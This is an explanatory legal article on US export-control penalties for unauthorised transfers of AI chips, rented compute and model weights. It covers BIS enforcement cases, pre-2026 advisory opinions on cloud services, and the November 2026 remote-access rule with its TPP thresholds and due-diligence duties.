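# Administrative penalties for unauthorised transfer of AI compute and model weights

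## What counts as an unauthorised transfer of compute or model weights?

Export controls are laws that set which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who abroad may have them. The United States applies them to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It greatly expanded its licensing requirements for those chips in October 2022, with China and Chinese companies as the main concern, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's overview, *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its detailed rules make up the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). If a company breaks these rules, BIS can fine it, revoke its licences or bar it from trade in controlled items without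 going to a criminal court. Lawyers call these punishments administrative penalties.

A transfer of chips, compute or model weights is unauthorised when the law requires a licence and the supplier has none or goes outside the terms of the one it holds. Compute is the computing power that chips supply, and a foreign AI developer can rent it without owning any chips. Model weights are the numbers that a trained model consists of, and a developer that obtains them can run the model itself. It is often harder to determine whether the law requires a licence, because the answer differs between chips, compute and weights and has changed several times since 2022.

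By the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to a jump in chip imports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, all regularly cited among the world's ten largest importers. In response, BIS (2026) released a rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the chip restrictions. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and made large-scale remote access subject to licensing. Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, without receiving them.

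### An example chain

The following six companies are invented, but arrangements like theirs are what the November 2026 rule is about.

- A chip designer in California sells AI chips and ships them to Taiwan.
- A server maker in Taiwan builds the chips into servers and ships those to Malaysia.
- A data centre owner in Malaysia provides a building, electricity and cooling.
- A cloud operator rents space in the building, installs the servers it has bought, and sells the use of them over the internet.
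- A reseller in Singapore buys computing time from the cloud operator in bulk and sells it on in smaller lots.
- A tenant, also a Singapore company, buys time from the reseller. Its parent company has its headquarters in China.

The tenant's engineers log in, upload their data, train a model on the servers in Malaysia and download the weights. No chip has gone to China, and perhaps no one involved has lied.

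The data centre owner and the cloud operator are both platforms, meaning companies that supply computing power or host models for others. The tenant is a restricted-country company, meaning that it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Its Singapore registration does not change that. The reseller does not change it either, because the November 2026 rule is based on which company ends up with the computing power, even when the direct customer is a different company, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

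### Shipping chips, renting them out, sending weights

A developer that receives the chips themselves can resell them or run them for years on any task, with no supplier able to see or stop the work. The AI-chip prosecutions that Morrison Foerster describes all concern shipments of physical chips. In one, from November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people with using a Florida company called Janford Realtor to buy chips for China. The defendants allegedly forged contracts to make it look as if the buyers were in Malaysia and Thailand. In the example chain, by contrast, the chips really do go to Malaysia and stay there.

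A developer that rents chips through the cloud can run the same calculations as one that owns them, but the cloud operator keeps some control. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the operator can stop the work at any time by closing the account. It can also record who logged in, when and from where. But closing the account is most effective during training. Once the developer has downloaded the finished weights, closing the account denies it future computing time but does not affect the model it already has.

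Model weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and nobody can recall a copy once it is sent. Anyone who has one can run the model, modify it or copy it again without paying for training, which would have used most of the compute. Suppose the cloud operator also hosts an American developer's model and sends the tenant a copy of the weights. A fine may make the operator more careful next time, but the tenant keeps the model. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed the specific US control on advanced model weights, which is a little surprising given how hard such a transfer is to undo.

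### How export control works

An exporter first checks whether its product is on the Commerce Control List, the BIS catalogue of controlled goods, software and technology, and under which entry. The entry and the destination country together determine whether the exporter needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for the transaction. Even when they do not require one, the exporter may still need a licence because of who will receive the item or what they will do with it. BIS tells companies that this also applies to transfers within a foreign country.

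The servers in the example could be exempt from one of the two checks and still be subject to the other. Since November 2026 a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia at all. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for recipients with a US headquarters or a US parent, provided the supplier reports the shipment. The server maker could therefore ship without a destination licence if the cloud operator belonged to an American group. The separate restriction on what the data centre does with the chips would still apply, because it has no exception for American-run data centres, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

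Exports, re-exports and in-country transfers can all require a licence. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States in any manner, so sending a file over a network can qualify. The term also covers releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a re-export as an actual shipment or transmission of an item covered by the EAR from one foreign country to another, in any manner. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country.

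The designer exports when it ships chips from California to Taiwan, and the server maker re-exports when it ships servers from Taiwan to Malaysia. The server maker is not an American company and may have no office in the United States, but it still falls under the EAR because the rules apply to the chips wherever they go. An in-country transfer doesn't require anything to move. If the cloud operator sold its servers to the company next door, or began using them for something quite different, that could be a transfer.

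The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign parties that may not receive controlled items without a licence. It names particular organisations, whereas the category of restricted-country company depends only on where a company has its headquarters. The tenant's parent can therefore be off the list and still bring the tenant under the November 2026 rule. In the EAR, knowledge means awareness of a fact or of a high probability that it is true. BIS's *Part 772* adds that this awareness can be inferred when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning the facts. A cloud operator that deliberately avoids asking about its tenants' parent companies may therefore be treated as knowing who they are.

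The basic breach is making a transfer without a required licence. BIS's *Part 764* lists others, including aiding someone else's violation, attempting or conspiring to commit one, making false statements to BIS, evading the rules, failing to keep required records, and dealing with an item while knowing that a violation connected with it has occurred or is about to occur.

### Administrative and criminal enforcement

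BIS has charged a company that neither made nor sold the controlled item. Nordic Maritime, a Singapore firm, leased a vessel carrying American seismic equipment that belonged to another company, Reflect Geophysical. Between May 2012 and April 2013, Nordic used the equipment to survey a gas field in Iranian waters. Reflect's lawyers had warned Nordic beforehand that this would break US law, and Nordic later received a copy of the licence, which did not allow use in Iran. BIS charged Nordic with re-exporting without a licence, acting with knowledge of a violation and making false statements to investigators. It charged Nordic's chairman, Morten Innhaug, with aiding and abetting.

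BIS's *In the Matters of Nordic Maritime* (2020) reports the outcome. An administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside the executive branch, found against both respondents on every charge and recommended a fine of about $31.4 million, twice the value of the survey contract. The final decision upheld the findings and barred both from trade in items under the EAR for 15 years. It sent the fine back to the judge, who had not compared it with the penalties in earlier cases.

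Such a case opens with a charging letter. BIS's *Part 766* gives the accused company 30 days to answer and the right to a hearing if it asks for one in time. The courts' rules of evidence do not apply at the hearing, and the judge may consider any relevant material. The judge recommends a decision, which the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, then affirms, changes or throws out. The agency that brings the charge therefore also makes the final decision, though a federal court can review it where the law allows. A company can avoid the hearing by settling, but BIS does not allow anyone to reopen or appeal a settled case.

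BIS has to show that a violation is more likely than not. It treats the basic offence of re-exporting without a licence as a strict-liability offence, one that requires no guilty state of mind, so it did not have to show that Nordic knew anything. The possible penalties, which do not include prison, are a fine, a ban on representing others before the agency, and a denial order. A denial order bars a party from transactions in items under the EAR and can revoke its existing licences.

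Only a criminal case can lead to prison, and BIS cannot bring one. The Justice Department prosecutes in federal court, where it must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused broke the law and did so wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A convicted individual faces up to 20 years in prison.

Authorities often pursue both kinds of case at once over the same facts. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes two examples with different outcomes. Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to exporting to a Chinese military university without a licence, and its combined civil and criminal penalties totalled $140 million. The German manufacturer Bosch paid BIS about $36 million in June 2026 over sales to Huawei, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute,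 citing the company's cooperation and voluntary self-disclosure of the violations.

Prosecutors would have great trouble proving wilfulness against a cloud operator that honestly took its tenant for an ordinary Singapore business. BIS would have an easier task, though not quite as easy as it had with Nordic, where equipment going to Iran needed a licence whatever anyone knew. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November 2026 restriction on data centres applies where a party has "knowledge" of the restricted use. BIS may therefore have to prove what the operator knew, or avoided knowing, to establish that the operator needed a licence at all.

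### A platform ships nothing

Nordic also took the equipment into Iranian waters, a physical movement that easily fitted the definition of a re-export. The designer and the server maker in the example are in the same position, since each sends a known product to a known address. The cloud operator's servers, by contrast, stay where they are, and the tenant receives the result of a calculation. For years BIS advised that a company selling computing capacity was outside the EAR because it was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale).

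The November 2026 rule gets round this by treating a change of end use as an in-country transfer. If a data centre starts to supply restricted-country companies with computing power on a large scale, BIS now regards the chips as having changed their end use, and therefore as having been transferred, even if they have not moved. WilmerHale doubts that ECRA clearly allows BIS to go so far. Even if it does, the rule fits some companies in the supply chain better than others. The cloud operator has possession of the chips. The data centre owner has them in its building but may never touch them or learn who uses them. The reseller has no chips, only a contract for computing time and a customer with a Singapore address.

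## Was renting out computing power an export before November 2026?

For most purposes, renting out computing power was not an export before November 2026. BIS took that view in January 2009, long before it restricted AI chips. Its advice, published in three advisory opinions, left companies free for almost eighteen years to rent out computers that they would have needed a licence to ship to the same customer. An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to a question about how the EAR apply to particular facts, and a company whose facts differ cannot count on the same answer.

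### The opinion of January 2009

BIS (2009) answered an enquirer's five questions about businesses that let customers store data or run programs over the internet on large pools of connected computers. The enquirer said the provider could not see which program a customer was running.

BIS said the EAR did not cover renting out computing power, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. Sending the customer a program for connecting to the service could be an export, however, unless the program was publicly available, as most were. Unpublished manuals and technical advice on using the service counted as technology under the EAR. Two providers could therefore rent out identical machines but have different legal positions because one had sent its customers a controlled program.

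The enquirer also asked who exports the results, for example when a customer uses rented machines to produce a controlled design file and then downloads it abroad. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States who has the authority to decide on and control sending an item out of the country. That authority belongs to a party that gets the main benefit of the transaction. BIS reasoned that the customer benefits from sending its own data, so the provider was not the exporter unless it acted as the customer's agent.

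BIS added that a customer abroad could not be the exporter either, because the definition requires an exporter to be in the United States. This left an odd gap in its reasoning, as BIS identified no exporter at all when the customer was foreign. Even so, the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) told its clients that the opinion put responsibility for compliance largely on the cloud user.

BIS also said that providers did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, because the service was outside the EAR. A provider that knew its customer would be involved in certain missile work did have to consider the customer's location, but still not its nationality.

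Another answer dealt with License Exception APP, a standing permission to export certain computers without an individual licence. One of its conditions barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines, in person or over a network. BIS held that a cloud provider that had acquired a computer under this exception was still bound by the condition. It waived the condition where a cloud spread work over many machines and nobody could tell which one a user had reached. The old law could therefore control remote access through conditions attached to the hardware when it was exported. According to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), BIS could have attached such conditions to its licences for AI chips going to foreign data centres, but historically it did not.

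### Foreign technicians, and software that stays on the server

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. In January 2011, BIS advised that cloud providers did not need a deemed export licence to employ foreign network administrators who might see customers' files. BIS reasoned that a provider was not the exporter of its customers' data, and so could not be making a deemed export of it.

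Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that BIS had misunderstood its own concept of a deemed export. Someone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is not an exporter in the ordinary sense, which is why the export is called "deemed". The objection is hard to answer because the definition BIS relied on in 2009 concerns items leaving the country, whereas the deemed-export rule exists for disclosures inside it.

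The opinion also left open who was responsible if the provider was not. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) concluded by elimination that it was the customer, reasoning that the administrator could not export the technology to himself. That left liability with the party least able to see the risk, since customers typically don't know where a provider's servers are or which nationalities its technicians hold.

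The last of the three opinions, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerns online shops whose customers use a program on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back while the program stays on the server. BIS reached the same conclusion for some encryption software that certain foreign governments could not have received without a licence. It acknowledged that technology might be exported in the process.

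deButts (2014), in *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, summed up the three opinions as an effective "safe harbor" for cloud providers. They did not have to police what customers did on their servers, although BIS would still hold them to whatever they actually knew.

### Weapons work and the "support" rule

A provider's knowledge mattered most under section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts the activities of "US persons", broadly American citizens, residents and companies. The section can apply to a service even when no controlled item is involved. In 2009 it required US persons to get a licence before performing any contract, service or employment that they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS told its enquirer that this restriction covered cloud computing. An American provider therefore needed a licence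 if it knew a customer was using its machines to design a missile in one of those countries, even though renting out the machines was otherwise unregulated.

The restriction probably applied to few providers, because it required knowledge, and a provider that had no duty to ask and could not see its customers' programs would seldom have had any. BIS also reminded the enquirer that the Treasury Department's separate sanctions rules might require a licence to serve some people and places.

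By 2025 section 744.6 also covered "support" by US persons for military-intelligence uses. It became one of the few tools BIS had for dealing with rented AI chips.

### The policy statement of May 2025

The chip controls that began in 2022 governed who received the hardware. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), before the November 2026 rule a supplier needed a licence to send advanced chips to a restricted-country company, even at an address in a third country. In October 2023, BIS said that China might use cloud services to undermine the controls and that it "continues to evaluate how it may approach this", as quoted in National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025). The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted some of these services, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce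 the rule.

That same week BIS (2025) published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. It described three situations in which a company might need a licence:

- A supplier sends advanced chips to a cloud or data centre company, knowing that the company will use them to train models for restricted-country companies.
- A company that already has the chips makes an in-country transfer, knowing that they will be used for such training.
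- A US person provides "support", or performs any contract or service, knowing that it may assist such training.

In each case, the licence requirement also depended on knowledge that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or a military-intelligence purpose. For example, a cloud operator that knew a Chinese retailer was renting its chips to train a customer-service chatbot would need no licence, because it would have no reason to expect a weapons or military-intelligence use. The same was true of other ordinary commercial training, however many chips it used.

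Still, the statement made it riskier for suppliers not to know how customers used their computing power. According to a law-firm summary, Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it made training AI models for a Chinese company a red flag for possible prohibited use. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) expected BIS to build future cases on the part of the definition of "knowledge" that covers awareness of a high probability. In guidance issued alongside the statement, BIS told suppliers to be wary of any cloud company that could not confirm its users were not headquartered in China. It also advised extra scrutiny of data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity for advanced chips.

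BIS also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List, even if the company had broken no rule, for training models on behalf of restricted-country companies if those models could support weapons or military-intelligence uses. A foreign cloud operator that needs a steady supply of American chips may have found this more worrying than a fine.

### The example chain under the old law

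Suppose the Singapore tenant with the Chinese parent trains a commercial model, and the cloud operator is a Malaysian company with no parent in a restricted country. On the usual reading of the law before November 2026, the tenant did not trigger a licence requirement for anyone in the chain. The table shows what each company would have had to do differently to risk a penalty.

| Company | What it did | What could have led to a penalty |
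|---|---|---|
| Chip designer and server maker | Shipped hardware to permitted buyers | Supplying the tenant directly without a licence, or supplying the operator while knowing of a weapons or military-intelligence use |
| Data centre owner | Provided space, power and cooling | Aiding a violation by one of the others |
| Cloud operator | Sold a service | Selling the servers to the tenant, sending it controlled software without a required licence, or turning the chips over to training that it knew was for a weapons or military-intelligence use |
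| Reseller | Sold the same service on | Sending controlled software without a required licence, or aiding a violation |
| Tenant | Used the service and downloaded its own results | Obtaining the chips themselves without a licence, or causing someone else to break the rules |

An American cloud operator would also have had to comply with section 744.6, and so would any American engineer working for the Malaysian one.

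Whether the operator needed a licence depended on the form of the deal. If it had sold the tenant ten servers and left them in the same racks in Malaysia, the sale would have been an in-country transfer to a restricted-country company and would have needed a licence. Renting the tenant the same ten servers for their whole working life would not have needed one.

### Chinese developers that rented abroad

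Chinese developers made wide use of this difference. In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Asia Times. The newspaper found no apparent breach of any law. Malaysia's government said at the time it was checking the reports (Fortune, 2025).

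Larger companies also trained models abroad. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) names Alibaba and ByteDance among the firms training models in South-East Asian data centres. The servers ran on Nvidia's H20 chip, which the United States had barred from export to China in April 2025. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reports that training had moved steadily offshore since that month, to foreign-owned data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

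Tan reports that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's leading-edge Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia to train systems for finance and science. That was enough to adapt an existing frontier model but, by Tan's estimate, orders of magnitude too few chips to train a new one. Tan also reports that Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider in December 2025 for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips, more than six times as many as INF Tech used.

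Tan calls such rentals "perfectly legal" and adds that Chinese companies could also have rented chips inside the United States. BIS has little power there, because selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export even if the company has a foreign parent. Chinese developers seem to have preferred other countries, most likely because American authorities can gather intelligence more easily at home.

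Tan suggests that the US government may have had reasons to leave the gap open: rentals let it see what Chinese developers were doing, kept customers for American cloud companies, and could still be restricted later. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* reports that by the summer of 2026 the enforcement arm of BIS was studying how Chinese firms rented chips abroad, though the article still describes the practice as legal.

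### BIS's claim that some renting was already unlawful

When BIS issued the November 2026 rule, it also said that part of the computing rental business had been illegal for years. Section 744.23, a provision from October 2023, restricts exports of advanced chips to third countries when the chips are "for an entity" that counts as a restricted-country company. National Law Review notes that the provision did not expressly mention computing power delivered as a service. BIS now reads it as covering chips sent to a data centre where such a company is the only remote user, or the main one, with more than half of the total computing power. WilmerHale reports that BIS has told companies in breach that they should submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

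This reading has some merit, because a data centre built and equipped for a single Chinese customer is, in plain English, "for" that customer. It also does not directly contradict the 2009 opinion, which was about the service a provider sells and did not address what a chip supplier must check before shipping.

The history mostly suggests that renting out computing power was not an export before November 2026. In the month that the "for an entity" wording appeared, BIS wrote that it was still considering how to deal with cloud access. It later backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones, which suggests that much of what it covers was previously outside them. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To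 Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) states without qualification that US export controls had not barred data centres from giving remote access. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of the earlier deployments "contestable".

Companies still can't safely ignore the claim, and Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) advises them to prioritise reviewing existing deployments. On BIS's reading, the server maker's shipment in the example chain would have needed a licence if it was meant for a data centre where the tenant would take more than half of the computing power, but would have been lawful without one if the tenant would take only a tenth. INF Tech's rental would raise the same question, and the answer would depend on what share of the Indonesian data centre's computing power its 2,300 chips supplied.

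## What does the November 2026 rule require of data centres and their suppliers?

The November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has knowledge that they are going to a data centre that gives restricted-country companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close US ally. The same requirement covers servers that contain the chips, and the associated software and technology. BIS decides applications case by case, and National Law Review reports that none of the EAR's standing licence exceptions is available unless BIS provides otherwise.

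In the rule, BIS uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "AI" because of Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The term is new, but according to Greenberg Traurig, the technical parameters that determine which chips need a licence have not changed.

### The threshold in chips

The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP", which is the sum of the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips in a group. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

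12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore give restricted-country companies up to 757 H100s (11,984,824 TPP) and stay under the limit. That is just under 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. The remaining rows are calculated from National Law Review's approximate TPP figures for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit | Their total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
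| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 12,000,656 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 12,007,506 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 12,024,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 12,042,000 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 | 12,960,000 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 | 15,552,000 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let suppliers send a customer 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. However, the new limit applies to what a data centre lets certain customers use, rather than to shipments.

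The best-known offshore rentals were all well above the limit. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan total 540 million TPP, 45 times the limit. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would total about seven times the limit if they were B200s. The 300 servers that four Chinese engineers rented in Malaysia would total about three times the limit if each held eight H100s.

TPP measures how fast the chips are, not how long a customer uses them. A tenant that rents 700 H100s for a year stays under the limit with 6.1 million chip-hours, while one that rents 800 for a day exceeds it with 19,200. A developer willing to wait can therefore do a lot of training without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24.

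BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so a cloud operator that gives the tenant 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Indonesia is over the limit if it runs the two sites as one system. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the computing power they sell to restricted-country customers separate from the rest.

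It is less clear whether BIS also adds up the TPP of different customers. Katten describes the limit as 12 million TPP for "a" restricted-country company, whereas WilmerHale describes it as what such "companies" receive. BIS uses both the singular and the plural in its preamble, the explanatory text published with the rule. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s from the same data centre, they would have 15.8 million TPP in total but only about 1.6 million each. The operator would need a licence on WilmerHale's wording and probably not on Katten's. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how TPP is added up among the main issues for companies to raise.

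### Whose access counts

The limit applies to access provided "to or for" a company from a restricted country. Katten lists 24 countries besides Macau, including Russia, Iran and Venezuela, though China is plainly the main target.

The word "for" extends the control to customers with no connection to those countries. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that this includes a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a restricted-country company, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company. One example is a Singapore consultancy that a Beijing bank hires to train a model.

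The part about providing models could apply much more widely. Suppose a Japanese developer trains its own model on 5,000 H100s in Osaka and licenses it to a Chinese carmaker. No Chinese company has used the data centre, but under BIS's wording the operator may need a licence. If "providing" included selling chatbot subscriptions, the same would be true of a great many developers, which BIS probably did not intend.

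BIS exempts computing power that a data centre supplies exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things. A system that generates new text, images or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations. A Chinese social media company could rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to rank videos, but the exemption would end if its engineers also used the chips to train a chatbot.

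The supplier has to send BIS a report listing the customer, the TPP provided and the checks it made. Katten also found that the regulation exempts operators serving recommender systems, although BIS writes in one part of the preamble that they will need a licence after 90 days. Courts usually give a regulation's text more weight than its preamble, but Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

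### A change of customer as a transfer

WilmerHale reports that BIS counts switching chips from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer. The operator therefore needs a licence to make the switch. If the control applied only when chips were sold, an operator could avoid it by importing them for local customers and signing up a Chinese customer later.

Suppose the cloud operator in the example chain has 2,000 H100s in Malaysia and uses them to serve local banks. In March 2027 the tenant rents 700 of them through the reseller. That comes to 11.1 million TPP, so nobody needs a licence under section 744.24. In June the tenant asks for 100 more, which would bring the total to 12.7 million TPP. The operator would have to get a licence before agreeing, even though the chips would not move or change owner.

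The rule applies to an operator even if it did not import the chips or take part in the original sale. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier that ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient that using them above the limit for restricted-country customers requires a licence, and that whoever uses or transfers them for that purpose must obtain it. An operator that has received this notice will find it hard to claim later that it did not know about the restriction.

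A company also cannot avoid section 744.24 by building the chips into a foreign product. Under the *de minimis* rule, the EAR normally do not cover a foreign-made product whose controlled American content is below a certain percentage, but a company that knows of a restricted use anywhere in the supply chain cannot rely on this. The Taiwanese server maker's products therefore stay under section 744.24 however much of their value comes from Taiwan.

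BIS's use of the in-country transfer leaves a large gap, because such a transfer by definition takes place in a foreign country. National Law Review concludes that the rule's wording does not cover data centres inside the United States. The tenant could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24.

### What suppliers have to find out

A supplier needs a licence under section 744.24 only if it has knowledge of the restricted use. BIS says in a note that a supplier wanting to show it had no such knowledge must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers and be able to hand that information over. Those checks must establish whether persons in Macau or an arms-embargoed country own or control any of the customers, directly or indirectly. BIS says it wants to stop companies escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or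 spinoffs".

If the data centre cannot or will not supply the information, BIS presumes that the supplier has knowledge unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. Suppose the server maker asks the cloud operator who uses its machines and learns that a Singapore reseller takes half of them and won't name its customers. Before shipping the next order, the server maker has to get the names, find other convincing evidence, or apply for a licence.

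Whether a supplier needs a licence under section 744.24 depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the note also requires suppliers to ask about ownership and control. For example, a Singapore start-up may have no parent company, but a Chinese investment fund may be its largest shareholder, with 30%. The supplier is supposed to find this out and then has to decide whether the fund's stake means it needs a licence. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be stretching the idea of an ultimate parent to include a company that has control without majority ownership.

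Many operators could not answer these questions today. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that existing contracts may not entitle them to information about their customers' customers. Katten recommends new contracts that forbid use or resale by restricted-country companies and let the operator audit, suspend or terminate the service. It also advises lenders to check a data centre's export-control position before financing it.

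BIS can also tell a company, by letter or by amending the EAR, that it needs a licence to send specified items to particular recipients.

### Services that began before the rule

A data centre that was already supplying restricted-country companies above the limit has 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Chips that were already on their way when BIS published the rule can travel under the old rules only if the shipment is complete within 30 days.

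The legal basis of the 90-day requirement is shaky. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. An operator that signed up its Chinese customer in 2025 and has changed nothing since has not obviously made a transfer, and without one it is hard to see what it could have done wrong. BIS warns that such operators will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that it would cut them off from new chips rather than fine them for the old ones. That may be as serious as a fine for a data centre that plans to expand or replace its hardware.

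Applying for a licence also carries a risk, because the application would disclose the existing service to BIS. BIS reads the older section 744.23 as having required a licence, since the provision took effect in November 2023, for chips sent to a data centre where a restricted-country company used more than half of the computing power. An operator with one dominant Chinese customer might therefore give BIS evidence of an earlier violation by its supplier or by itself. BIS encourages voluntary self-disclosure in such cases, though Katten advises companies to see a lawyer first.

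### The over-half test and the five countries

BIS intends to apply its reading of section 744.23 alongside the new limit in section 744.24, and the two can give different results. If a small data centre has 100 H100s and rents 60 of them to a Chinese company, the customer has less than 1 million TPP, far below the limit. But it is the main user, so on BIS's reading the supplier needs a licence under section 744.23. If a data centre with 100,000 H100s rents 1,000 to the same company, the customer is over the limit, with 15.8 million TPP, but is not the main user because it has only 1% of the computing power.

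Suppliers now also need a licence, whoever the customer is, to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. BIS chose these five because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up with prohibited users. It considers how well the country's export controls work and how far its authorities cooperate. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries, and BIS has also threatened trade measures against governments that tolerate evasion.

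In the example chain, the server maker would need this licence even if all of the cloud operator's customers were Malaysian hospitals. If the operator belonged to an American group, the server maker would instead have to report to BIS by the first business day of the month after each transaction. The report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Over time, these reports should give BIS a fairly detailed inventory of the chips that American groups operate in the five countries.

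BIS added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, effective 23 November 2026, four days after the rule began to apply. A list of related federal rules published with PRIA's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025) gives only general national-security and foreign-policy grounds for the additions, so they may be unrelated to rented computing power.

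### Did Congress give BIS this power?

ECRA lets BIS control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items, but it does not list remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control, license and penalise remote access too. The House of Representatives passed the bill, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Two Republican senators, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, sponsor the Senate version, S. 3519. Neither version has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

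The bill is the best evidence against BIS's authority over remote use. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported it, apparently believing it needed a change in the statute, and that Congress described the bill as expanding BIS's authority. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Security Act*, the official cost estimate, states that BIS can license and penalise exports but "is not authorized" to do so when foreign entities use the technology remotely. BIS had advised since 2009 that a company renting out computing power ships nothing to the customer.

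BIS has some good answers. An agency may support a bill to remove doubt or to gain wider powers, and a bill that has not passed is weak evidence of what Congress meant when it enacted ECRA in 2018. This bill would give BIS more power than it has now taken. The Congressional Budget Office describes it as covering network connections between foreign and US entities, which would seem to include cloud services run from inside the United States. The office also describes BIS's powers "under its current regulations", which BIS can change without Congress.

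Section 744.24 is formally a control on chips. The part that applies to suppliers has a fairly secure legal basis, because BIS has long required licences for shipments when the exporter knows of a prohibited use. Even if a server maker knows that its servers will go to a data centre serving Chinese companies on a large scale, BIS is still regulating a shipment of servers.

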